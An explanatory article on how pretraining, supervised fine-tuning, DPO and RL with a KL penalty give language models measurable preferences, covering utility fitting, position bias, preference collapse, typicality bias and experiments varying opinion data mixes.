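# How training gives AI models their preferences, and whether those preferences can be inspected and corrected

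## What it means for a model to prefer something

Language models usually name Nike when asked for a running shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found a switch of this kind in 26 of 42 product categories across 102 models. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. The tendency to favour Brooks came from training, not from a rule written by an engineer. Many other tendencies arose the same way, such as favouring one answer over another, one kind of task, or text that resembles the model's own.

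In research on models, a preference is a systematic tendency to choose one thing over another, or to score it higher, when nothing in the task calls for it. The definition concerns only behaviour. *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which tested which tasks 20 models choose, likewise uses the word to mean a disposition to choose, and takes no position on whether a model has experiences. The tendency has to be systematic because models generate text with some randomness, so a single answer proves little. A model that recommends Brooks to a user who asked for a specialist running brand is following the request, so that recommendation doesn't count as a preference.

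### Where a preference shows

The most direct way to look for a model's preferences is to check the probability it gives to a text. Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. After any stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a phrase is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. These products soon become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead and call the sum the log-probability. For example, a brand name whose two tokens have probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.18 and a log-probability of about −1.7.

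Perplexity puts the same information on a per-token scale. It is e raised to the negative of the average log-probability per token. The brand name above has a perplexity of about 2.4, which is roughly equivalent to a choice among 2.4 equally likely tokens at each step. Low perplexity means the text is easy for the model to predict.

Parikh measures a preference by starting the model's reply with "I'd pick" and comparing the probabilities of the brands that could follow. The method needs no sampling and works even on models that cannot yet hold a conversation. But it puts long names such as Singapore Airlines at a disadvantage, because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. This bias largely cancels out when comparing the same name across successive versions of a model. The probabilities also do not always match what the model goes on to write, as Parikh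 found with one of the models he followed through training.

A preference can also show in how a model judges text. A judge model is a language model that decides which of two answers is better, while a reward model scores a single answer. Researchers can also have a model choose between options that are not answers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) described 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot, and had models choose between two at a time. Wang and colleagues offered pairs of questions and required the model to answer the one it picked.

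These readings can conflict. A model might rate a style highly when judging text but rarely write in it, so a claim that a model prefers something is incomplete unless it says how researchers measured the preference.

### What each training stage adjusts

Training changes the parameters at every stage. The stages differ in the data and in what counts as an improvement.

In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers run a huge body of text through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions as an assistant would.

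Everything after pretraining is post-training, which normally begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers train the model to imitate example answers in conversations. The measure of error is the same as in pretraining, but *Lecture 2* of Lambert's course on post-training explains that usually only the assistant's tokens count towards it. The user's words serve as context, so the model learns how to respond rather than how to ask. SFT also adjusts the model with a step size ten to a hundred times smaller than in pretraining.

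Training then uses preference data, which consist of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each pair labelled with the answer that a human or another model judged better. This label is only relative. Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one may just be less wrong, clearer or safer. Labellers also favour things they weren't asked to, such as long answers or answers that agree with them, and the model can learn these preferences.

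Developers can use the pairs in two ways. One is to train a reward model, commonly a language model with an added output that returns a single number, so that the chosen answer scores higher than the rejected one. During reinforcement learning (RL), the model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as GRPO makes high-scoring answers more probable. The algorithm tries to maximise the average reward minus β times a distance from the starting model. The subtracted term is called the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The larger β is, the closer the model stays to its starting point and the less it can change to increase its reward. For mathematics and similar tasks, an automatic check of the answer can replace the reward model.

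The other way is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, again measured against the starting model.

The amount of data used at each stage varies widely. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert gives about 10,000 examples for SFT, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for RL. Tülu 3, a fully open recipe from 2024, uses about a million SFT examples, a million preference pairs and only about 10,000 prompts for RL with checkable answers. The order of the stages also varies. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, went through SFT, then RL, then SFT again on about 800,000 samples, then more RL. The makers of the leading commercial models do not publish their full recipes, so the simple sequence of SFT, preference data and RL mainly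 fits open models, whose stages outsiders can follow.

### Turning choices into utility scores

A list of several thousand pairwise choices is hard to read. Researchers therefore fit one number to each option, its utility score, so that the differences between the numbers reproduce the choices. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option a positive strength and sets the chance that A beats B at A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e raised to a score u, and dividing top and bottom by A's strength, gives

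P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B))).

When two options have equal scores, the model has a 50% chance of choosing either one. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring option a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a utility of 3 has no meaning alone. Some papers rescale the scores to Elo points, the units used in chess ratings. One unit of u is about 174 Elo points. Wang and colleagues typically found a gap of 600 points between a model's most and least favoured kinds of question, which corresponds to a 97% chance of choosing the favoured one.

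Training a reward model uses the same formula, with the score r in place of u. The training error for a pair is −log P(chosen over rejected), which shrinks as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

Some sets of choices can't be fitted with scores. If a model picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that it will pick A over C 88% of the time. If it mostly picks C over A instead, its preferences are circular, and no set of scores reproduces its choices. Researchers therefore need to test whether real models choose coherently enough for the scores to mean much. Mazeika and colleagues instead use a Thurstonian model, which gives each option a bell curve rather than a single value, so an option can have a high average utility and still produce erratic choices. Lambert calls Bradley-Terry a useful approximation,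 and adds in *Lecture 8* that human preferences, from which reward models learn, shift with time and framing and have several dimensions that a single score merges.

### Why both orders are necessary

Many models tend to choose whichever option comes first, or whichever comes second. If researchers always list Nike before Brooks, a model that usually chooses the first option will appear to strongly prefer Nike. Researchers can correct for this by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results. A model that always chooses the first option will then pick each brand exactly 50% of the time and look indifferent.

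The order of the options can strongly affect which one a model chooses. Wang and colleagues offered Llama 3.3 70B pairs of professional tasks and estimated a 257-fold preference for the first option over the second. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which models chose between human-written and model-written descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film. Across the 27 runs with usable records, the share of items decided by order alone ranged from 8% to 84%, with a median of 40%.

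An average of 50% is ambiguous. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) gave models two sentences and asked whether the first was more stereotypical than the second. In an extreme case, the probability of picking the stereotypical sentence was 1.00 when it came first and 0.005 when it came second. The mean is 0.50, and only the gap between the two orders shows that the answer depended on position. They therefore report the mean as the measure of preference and the separate values as the measure of position.

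Mazeika and colleagues interpret such cases more charitably. When they offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option was labeled A. It chose the money in both orders when the sum was $10,000, and the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000. They concluded that a model answers "A" both times to express indifference when the format doesn't allow a tie. Utility scores also predict held-out choices better when they average over the two orders. The example is persuasive for GPT-4o and that pair, but not every position effect has to mean indifference, because a strong enough habit of choosing one position can also hide a real preference.

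Averaging over both orders can understate a preference. Suppose A's utility exceeds B's by 1, and the first position adds a bonus of 2. The model picks A 95% of the time when A comes first and 27% of the time when it comes second. The average is 61%, well below the 73% that the utilities imply. In Żatuchin's data, Llama 3.1 70B chose model-written product descriptions about 20 percentage points less often when the text was its own. But its choice depended on order for 72% of those items, compared with 26% of the others, and the difference nearly vanished among items where order did not decide the choice. Wang and colleagues correct for position by adding a term for it to the Bradley-Terry formula and estimating it along with the utilities. At a minimum, studies need to test both orders, and a reported 50% needs to be accompanied by the separate figure for each order.

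### Stated, revealed and correct

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which economists infer from what people do. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) applies this distinction to language models. It defines a stated preference as the principle a model gives when asked a general question, and a revealed preference as the pattern in its decisions about concrete scenarios. Wang and colleagues object that a scenario about a runaway trolley is still hypothetical and has no consequences for the model, so their experiments require the model to carry out what it chose. By that standard, the choices between world states in *Utility Engineering* are stated preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues also say.

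The stricter design is better evidence about what a deployed model will do, though the two designs differ less than their names suggest. In both, the model begins by writing a letter, A or B, and nobody knows whether having to do a task matters to a model in the way that losing money matters to a person. The question format matters at least as much as the choice of design. Researchers usually force a choice, which makes a strong preference, a weak one and uncertainty look alike. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that letting models answer abstract questions neutrally, with "it depends" or "both are equal", brought their stated preferences much closer to their forced choices in concrete scenarios. When neutral answers were allowed in the scenarios too, many models kept giving them, and the correlation between stated preferences and scenario choices fell to around zero or below. A reported gap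 between what models say and what they do may therefore come partly from the question format.

A judge model that picks a correct proof over a faulty one has shown competence, and calling that a preference would make the term meaningless. The distinction is harder to draw when a choice could reflect either quality or taste. Żatuchin's re-analysis confirms that all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. The descriptions covered the same products, so the models do disagree with people, but human judges can also be wrong about which description is better. Researchers can reduce this doubt by comparing answers that an independent standard rates as equal, or by rewriting both answers in one style and checking whether the model's choice stays the same. The shoe example needs the same care. Brooks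 may be a sensible recommendation for a runner, so the switch from Nike is evidence of taste only to the extent that other brands would have served the user just as well.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theoretical work derives what a training objective favours under stated assumptions. It can show that a mechanism is possible, but not whether it operates in a given model. Controlled experiments come closest to proving a cause, since researchers change one ingredient of the training data and hold the rest fixed, but a result from a small model and an artificial dataset may not carry over to a commercial model. Comparing models with known histories shows the stage at which a tendency appears, but not what in that stage produced it. The histories may also be too similar, as with the three training pipelines that Parikh followed stage by stage, which come from one laboratory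 and share much of their recipe. Tests of finished models can cover many systems and measure how strong a preference is, but they provide little evidence of its origin. Wang and colleagues, who had no base models to compare, state that they cannot tell which of their findings began in pretraining. Measurements inside the network can find a pattern of activity that predicts a choice. Because the pattern may not cause the choice, researchers also steer the model by adding the pattern while it runs and checking whether the choice changes. A successful repair shows that an intervention changes the behaviour on the tests that followed it, but the intervention may not have addressed the cause, and the preference may reappear on a question that nobody tried.

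## What the training objectives imply

Every training stage has an objective, a quantity that the algorithm is designed to raise or lower. With a few assumptions, researchers can work out the probabilities a model would give to its answers if training reached the best value of that quantity, and compare them with the preferences in the data. Most of these calculations need only two possible answers, A and B, and are easier with odds than with probabilities. A 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of B are odds of 3 to 1 for A.

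### Next-token prediction copies frequencies

Suppose a phrase about running shoes occurs 100 times in the pretraining data, followed by Nike 70 times and by Brooks 30 times. If the model gives Nike a probability of q and Brooks the rest, its average error on these texts is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q).

The error is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.61 at q = 0.7 and 0.76 at q = 0.9. Its slope, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.7, so the model minimizes its error by reproducing the 70/30 split. A more confident model does worse because it gives the 30 Brooks texts a very low probability.

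These frequencies reflect how often people write about a shoe, not how good it is. They also differ between contexts. If articles that recommend shoes mention Brooks more often than other texts do, a model that copies the frequencies in each will switch brands depending on how the question is worded. This is one possible explanation for the switches Parikh found.

A 70/30 split is a mild preference, but it can become absolute depending on how developers generate text. If the software always picks the most likely answer, the model names Nike every time. More often, developers sample at a temperature T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 keeps the split at 70/30, while a temperature of 0.5 changes it to 84/16.

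The calculation assumes that the network can give each context its own probabilities and that training finds the minimum. Real networks share their parameters across contexts, and most long stretches of text occur only once, so the model has to generalise from similar ones. SFT minimises the same error on far less data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that SFT has no built-in bias towards making answers too uniform, although many researchers expect one. Depending on the model and the dataset, answers could be more alike or more varied than those in the target data.

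### The optimum under a KL penalty

RL scores the model's answers instead of giving it example answers whose frequencies it could copy. If the algorithm maximised only the average reward, the best policy would always give the highest-scoring answer, however small its lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL with a reward learned from human ratings. If 51% of raters prefer one answer to another, an accurate reward model scores it slightly higher, and a model tuned only to maximise that reward gives it 100% of the time.

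The KL penalty prevents this by making it costly to move away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the tuned model's, and r(y) for the reward. The algorithm maximises the average of

r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

and the best possible model is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Xiao and colleagues credit this result to the 2023 paper that introduced DPO. The proof is short. Solving the second formula for r(y) and substituting it into the first turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. The first term is a constant. The divergence is zero when the two models are identical and positive otherwise, so the maximum is at π = π*.

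When two answers are compared, Z cancels out, and the new odds of B over A are the old odds times exp((r_B − r_A)/β). Suppose the starting model favours A by 3 to 1, B's reward is higher by 1, and β = 1. The odds of B become 2.72/3, or 0.91, which is a probability of 48%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a reward difference of 1 means that 73% of raters preferred B, yet a perfectly trained model would still choose A slightly more often.

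The probability of B for other starting points and penalties, with the same reward lead of 1, is:

| β | Start: even | Start: 3 to 1 for A | Start: 99 to 1 for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 48% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 71% | 7% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.6% |

The tuned model keeps the starting model's preference when the penalty is strong and exaggerates the raters' preference when it is weak. Setting β to 0.48 would give exactly 73% in the middle column but the wrong figure in the other two. Xiao and colleagues show that the tuned model matches the raters on every pair only if β = 1 and the starting model has no preference among the answers, but a language model always has some preference. Replacing the KL divergence with another measure from the same family does not remove the bias.

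Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum of the starting log-probability, the reward divided by β, and a constant. This sum also appears in explanations of how training data can convey a preference that is never mentioned in the data.

### How a 70/30 vote becomes near certainty

DPO has the same optimum. The method takes the change in the log-odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one since training began, multiplies it by β, and uses the result as the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose many raters label the same pair and 70% of them choose A. The training error is lowest when the formula gives 70%, which requires

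β × (change in log-odds) = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847.

With β = 0.1, the log-odds of A over B have to rise by 8.47, which multiplies the odds by exp(8.47), or about 4,800. A model that began undecided then picks A 99.98% of the time, and even one that began at 3 to 1 for B ends up at about 1,600 to 1 for A. With β = 1, the undecided model would end at 70/30, the same as the raters. Using a reward model and RL gives the same numbers, because a reward model trained on these labels learns a gap of 0.847 and RL divides it by β.

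In the extreme form of this bias, which Xiao and colleagues call preference collapse, the tuned model virtually ignores the minority's preference. They calculate that at β = 0.1 an answer with more than 70% support gets over 99% of the probability. However, they think the starting model is a more important cause, as in the last column of the table. They generated two responses to each prompt and compared the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, gave them before RL. Very often, the starting model gave one response nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more evenly spread. They suspect length is responsible, since longer responses tend to have lower probabilities. If so, part of the imbalance has little to do with opinions. Two responses can recommend the same shoe and still have very different probabilities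 because one is longer, but a user is affected by the total probability of all responses that recommend that shoe.

The DPO calculation also needs many independent labels for each pair. Preference datasets often have only one, so the vote is 100/0. The error then keeps falling as the odds grow, with no finite optimum, and only conflicting labels on similar pairs, small step sizes and short training limit the odds. Labels from one rater aren't independent either, because someone who labels hundreds of pairs applies the same tastes to all of them. Lambert notes that developers often collect ratings on a scale, such as from "much better" to "slightly better", and then reduce them to a binary label, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. Controlled experiments that vary the data mix can measure how much amplification remains.

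### Matching the raters instead

To avoid collapse, Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus of −log π(y). Averaged over answers, this bonus is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its variety. The optimum is then proportional to exp(r(y)), which doesn't depend on β or the starting probabilities. A reward gap of 0.847 now produces a 70/30 split whatever the model preferred before. They propose this only for questions without a single correct answer. If 30% of raters choose a wrong sum, the model should not give that answer 30% of the time.

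However, the starting model's probabilities also keep the text readable. Without them, the perplexity of OPT-1.3B rose to about 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard RL, and one sample from Llama-2-7B was just the word "thank" repeated. The researchers therefore use the entropy bonus only for responses to which the starting model assigns a high enough probability, and keep the KL penalty for the rest.

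The measure of success was the divergence between the tuned model's preferences and the reward model's on pairs of responses. For Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the divergence fell by 29%, from 2.23 to 1.57. For OPT-1.3B, the largest reduction was 41%. At β = 0.1, where amplification is strongest, the divergence for Llama-2-7B fell by only 13%, from 1.53 to 1.33. In the 29% case, the method also lengthened the average response from 108 to 254 tokens and reduced the entropy of the output, although it is meant to preserve variety. Both models are small and old. The method also targets the reward model's preferences, so it doesn't remove any bias in the reward model.

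### How real training departs from the optimum

A KL penalty rules out complete collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves from the formula that every answer with a non-zero starting probability keeps a non-zero probability. But this guarantee is weak in practice, because a user will almost never see an answer with odds of 1 to 4,800.

The penalty also does little to stop a model from dropping an answer, because it averages over the tuned model's answers, and an answer the model no longer gives hardly enters the average. If a model goes from choosing A and B equally often to choosing A 99.9% of the time, its KL divergence from the starting model is 0.69, and it would not rise above that even if B vanished. Averaging over the starting model's answers instead gives 2.76, and this figure grows without limit as B disappears. *ARMOR* (2026) tracked both quantities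 during RL. Raising the penalty's weight, β, greatly reduced the divergence averaged over the tuned model's answers, but the divergence averaged over the starting model's answers fell much more slowly, and the tuned model had dropped some of the starting model's ways of reasoning.

When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the formula implies no new preference among correct answers. It multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, so two correct methods that the starting model used at a ratio of 3 to 1 should stay at 3 to 1. This assumes that the network can represent any set of probabilities, but real networks cannot. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a qualitative prediction that when the network cannot represent the ideal solution and β is small, training tends towards a narrow set of reliably correct answers, because any gain in the share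 of correct answers outweighs the penalty for moving away from the starting model. RL could therefore create a preference for one correct method over another even though both earn the same reward.

Developers can't simply choose a large β. *PrAg-PO* (2026) treats β = 0.04 as a strong penalty for GRPO on mathematics problems. At that value, the formula's optimum multiplies the odds by exp(25), or about 72 billion, for a reward difference of 1, which no training run approaches. In the paper's experiments, the penalty delayed the collapse of training but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method, which varies the prompts. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds a similar trade-off through a theoretical analysis. A KL penalty preserves some of the variety in outputs that would otherwise keep falling, but the model fits the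 training tasks less well. The trade-off is worthwhile only if the starting model is already reasonably capable.

Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the distortion. Xiao and colleagues focus on the KL term, which carries over the starting model's bias. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the problem to maximising average reward, which the KL term opposes, and proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome. The formula supports both views, depending on β. The starting preference is the main source of distortion at β = 1, and the reward is at β = 0.1.

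### Typicality bias

So far the raters' labels have been an accurate record of what they value. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also favour familiar, predictable text regardless of its quality. They call this typicality bias, and they cite psychological findings that people like things they have met before and tend to trust text that is easy to read. In their model, the reward is the true value of the answer plus α times its log-probability under the base model:

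r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π₀(y).

Putting this into the KL optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

The tuned model therefore raises the base probabilities to a power above 1, which has the same effect as a lower temperature. If α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the power is 3. If two equally good answers have base probabilities of 60% and 40%, cubing gives 0.216 and 0.064, which rescale to 77% and 23%. Without typicality bias, they would have stayed at 60% and 40%. Among equally good answers, the bias thus favors those that were already more likely, and it matters most for jokes, stories and other requests with many such answers. Even if the reward model reproduced the ratings perfectly, the bias could cause mode collapse, in which a model keeps giving a few stock answers.

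*Verbalized Sampling* tests for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each response separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the response to which a base model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The researchers estimated α at 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5. A response that was one standard deviation more typical had 1.42 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave α estimates of 0.46 to 0.49.

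Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality, though. A clearer response may be both more probable and more helpful, so some of the estimated bias may be good judgement by the raters. This problem is worse in a second test, which did not match the responses for correctness. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in roughly 52% to 62% of pairs. One of the datasets has labels from GPT-4, so the pattern isn't limited to human raters.

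The estimates of α also can't be used directly in the formula, because they refer to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For two answers of 100 tokens each, 0.57 per token is equivalent to 0.0057 for the whole answer. At β = 0.1, the power is then 1.06 rather than 6.7, and a 60/40 split becomes only 61/39. The bias can still have a large effect, because typicality varies a lot between long answers. At β = 0.1, the advantage of 1.42 for one standard deviation is raised to the tenth power, which gives about 33. The derivation also assumes that RL starts from the base model. If RL starts after SFT, the bias favours text that is typical of the base model, which may differ from what the SFT model would write.

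The paper's proposed remedy, also called Verbalized Sampling, changes only the prompt. For example, the user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives its most typical reply to any prompt, and the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied list. Across models, a diversity score based on differences in meaning rose from 11.4 to 21.9 for poems, from 22.2 to 34.7 for stories and from 30.0 to 62.5 for jokes. Larger models gained more, while weaker ones sometimes wrote worse answers.

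Much of this gain comes from asking for a list. Requests for five answers without probabilities scored 18.3, 29.6 and 58.8, achieving between 59% and 89% of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that Verbalized Sampling had no advantage over simply asking for all the answers. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o covered 92.8% with the plain request and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. The success of a list prompt is also weak evidence for typicality bias, because asking for a list would probably help regardless of what caused the collapse. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, so the preference returns when a user asks for a single answer.

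### Traits that accompany the preferred answer

A model can also learn a preference that no rater has. Suppose raters always choose the better of two answers, and the better answer is longer in 80% of pairs. Length is easier to measure than quality, so a reward model that can't measure quality perfectly may rely on length. A reward model that uses only length is right 80% of the time, and its error is lowest when it scores the longer answer higher by log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. In RL with β = 0.1, this gap multiplies the odds of the longer of two equally good answers by 4^10, or about a million.

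Any trait that tends to accompany the preferred answer can serve as a shortcut in this way. Real reward models use many traits together, so each has a smaller effect than in the example above, but the training error alone cannot show whether raters value a trait or whether it merely accompanies one they value. Lambert gives an example when explaining how developers create preference pairs automatically. The request is for a poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with "g". The chosen poem follows the rule, and the rejected poem was generated from a prompt that omitted it. The rejected poem also happened to be worse, so training on such pairs could teach the rule, better poetry, or some other difference between the poems.

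Raters often do have the unwanted preference, such as a liking for long answers or for agreement (sycophancy). Lambert adds formatting habits and prefix bias, in which the beginning of an answer influences the rating too much. Length and formatting biases are easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which comes from a human tendency that labelling instructions rarely cover. It is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the answers, since people may reward agreement with their own views. Later studies have measured several of these biases in preference datasets.

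### Ratings without a preference behind them

All these calculations assume that a rating expresses something the rater prefers. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often doesn't. The paper draws on Converse's 1964 study of public opinion, in which many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind, so a different wording produces a different answer. Raters may also understand the criterion differently. "Helpful" can mean informative to one rater and emotionally supportive to another. Each may apply their own meaning consistently, so repeating the question would not reveal the difference.

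The researchers searched two datasets with 100-point scales for people who had rated very similar items more than once. In PRISM, which covers conversations with AI models, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, which covers the harmfulness of prompts, they differed by that much in 36% of 673 pairs. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" followed by an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100. A PluriHarms rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

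In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and response. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. These counts cover only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so they do not show that most ratings reflect no real preference. The researchers accept that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. They also regard a rater who chooses A in 75% of contexts as having a weak but real preference that developers can reasonably use.

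In PluriHarms, meaningless ratings did not seem to cancel out, though one might expect them to in a large dataset. The more consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this may come from the scale itself, since a rater who gives nearly everything 100 has little room to be inconsistent. PluriHarms does not show that removing these raters produces a better reward model.

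Ratings from people with no preference cancel out if those people choose at random, and their only effect is to move a 70/30 vote, for example, closer to 50/50. But suppose 80% of raters are evenly divided between two answers, and the other 20% have no preference and pick the longer one. The vote is then 60/40 for the longer answer. At β = 0.1, DPO multiplies the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so a model that began with even odds would give the longer answer 98% of the time.

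## Experiments that vary the mix of training data

The formulas describe what perfect training would do with a known vote. To find out what real training does, researchers train several copies of a model, changing only the proportions of the training data.

### Eleven mixes of two groups' opinions

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, did this with political and social opinions. They used OpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had at most a high school diploma, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else. For each comparison, they kept only the questions on which the two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale, which left 200 questions for party, 156 for education and 104 for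 religion.

Half of the questions were for training. A language model reworded each of these in 25 ways, which gave 2,500 examples for the party comparison and fewer for the other two. The other half were kept out of training to test whether a preference spreads to new questions.

The researchers then made eleven versions of each dataset. The questions are the same in every version, but the share of examples that favour the first group's answer, p, rises from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. In SFT, the model imitates the first group's answer in a share p of the examples and the second group's answer in the rest. In DPO, every pair contains both answers, and the first group's answer is the chosen one in a share p of the pairs. In GRPO, the reward goes to the first group's answer with probability p each time a question comes up.

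They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They trained each with SFT alone, or with SFT followed by DPO, GRPO, or both in either order. SFT always came first because the base models could not answer in the required format and chose option 1 on at least 95% of the questions. Every stage before the last used a 50/50 mix, so the last stage normally started from a model that favoured neither group.

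The agreement score counts the questions on which the model's most probable answer matches each group's most common answer:

agreement = matches with group 1 / (matches with group 1 + matches with group 2).

An agreement score of 0.5 means that the model matches both groups equally often. The amplification score is how far agreement overshoots the mix. It equals agreement − p when p is above 0.5, and p − agreement when p is below 0.5. When 60% of the party examples gave the Democratic answer, Llama 3.1 8B had an agreement score of 0.72 after SFT. It matched Democrats on about 72 of the 100 training questions and Republicans on about 28, so its amplification score was 0.72 − 0.60 = 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

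### How much training amplified the mix

The table shows Liu and colleagues' amplification scores in percentage points, averaged over the three models and the three comparisons. It leaves out the 0, 50 and 100% mixes, where amplification is impossible or undefined. The highest possible average is 25.

| Training order | Training questions | Lowest and highest | New questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +15.4 | +13.2 to +17.3 | −5.0 |
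| SFT, DPO | +16.5 | +13.6 to +18.0 | −6.6 |
| SFT, GRPO | +8.9 | +1.1 to +15.2 | −7.7 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | +4.4 | +0.2 to +8.4 | −10.3 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | +12.9 | −5.7 to +17.6 | −8.8 |

On the training questions, 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and training order amplified the imbalance in the mix. The exception was Qwen3 8B on education with DPO last. On new questions, the models still moved towards the group that dominated the mix, but their imbalance was smaller than the mix's. Most of the movement happened as a group's share of the mix rose from 30 to 70%, and making the dataset more lopsided than that changed little.

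Much of the amplification after SFT comes from the agreement score, which counts only the most probable answer. This helps explain why the amplification seems to contradict the calculation that next-token prediction copies frequencies. If a model reproduced a 60/40 split perfectly on every question, the Democratic answer would always rank first and agreement would be 1.0. If the answers instead fell at random across the 25 wordings, Democrats would have the majority on about 85% of the questions. The measured 0.72 is below both figures. When the researchers used the probabilities of all the options and the groups' full range of answers, amplification persisted on average but shrank for every training order, and most for SFT. A user who always receives the most probable answer would still get the larger imbalance.

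GRPO departs from the theory in the other direction, shifting the model less than predicted. The study set GRPO's KL penalty to zero, so the optimum at a 60/40 mix is to give the Democratic answer every time, but Llama 3.1 8B only reached an agreement of 0.70. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training signal runs out. GRPO compares eight sampled answers to the same question, and when nearly all of them are the same, their rewards hardly differ. DPO makes models more confident in their answers, which would explain why GRPO changed models least when it followed DPO.

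Interpreting a balanced score also requires knowing the model's confidence, which the study measures from 0, when all options are equally probable, to 1, when one option has all the probability. After training on the 50/50 mix, confidence was below 0.25 for SFT but about 0.7 or higher for every order that included DPO. A DPO model can therefore score 0.5 by firmly giving the Democratic answer to half of the questions and the Republican answer to the other half. The DPO formula may explain this high confidence. With β = 0.1, the value used in this study, training raises the ratio between two answers to the tenth power, so if 14 of a question's 25 wordings favour one answer and 11 the other, the odds become about 11 to 1.

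Reasoning before answering reduced amplification. For this test, GPT-5.4 wrote a short chain of reasoning supporting each assigned answer, and the models learned to reason before choosing an option. Agreement then rose roughly in line with the mix, so the models still acquired the preference but didn't exaggerate it. Reasoning doesn't make models neutral in general, however. The researchers also tested the developers' own instruction-tuned versions of the models, without any opinion training. On the questions held back from training, their agreement scores were on average 0.14 away from 0.5 when they answered directly and 0.21 away when they reasoned first.

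### Opinions or option numbers

The training data always listed a question's options in the same order, numbered from 1. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order at test time, the effect of the mix usually reversed too, so a model trained on mostly Democratic answers tended to side with Republicans. The models had largely learned to answer a question with a particular number, regardless of the text beside it. Replacing the numbers with letters weakened the effect of the mix, while rewording the instructions in two ways made little difference.

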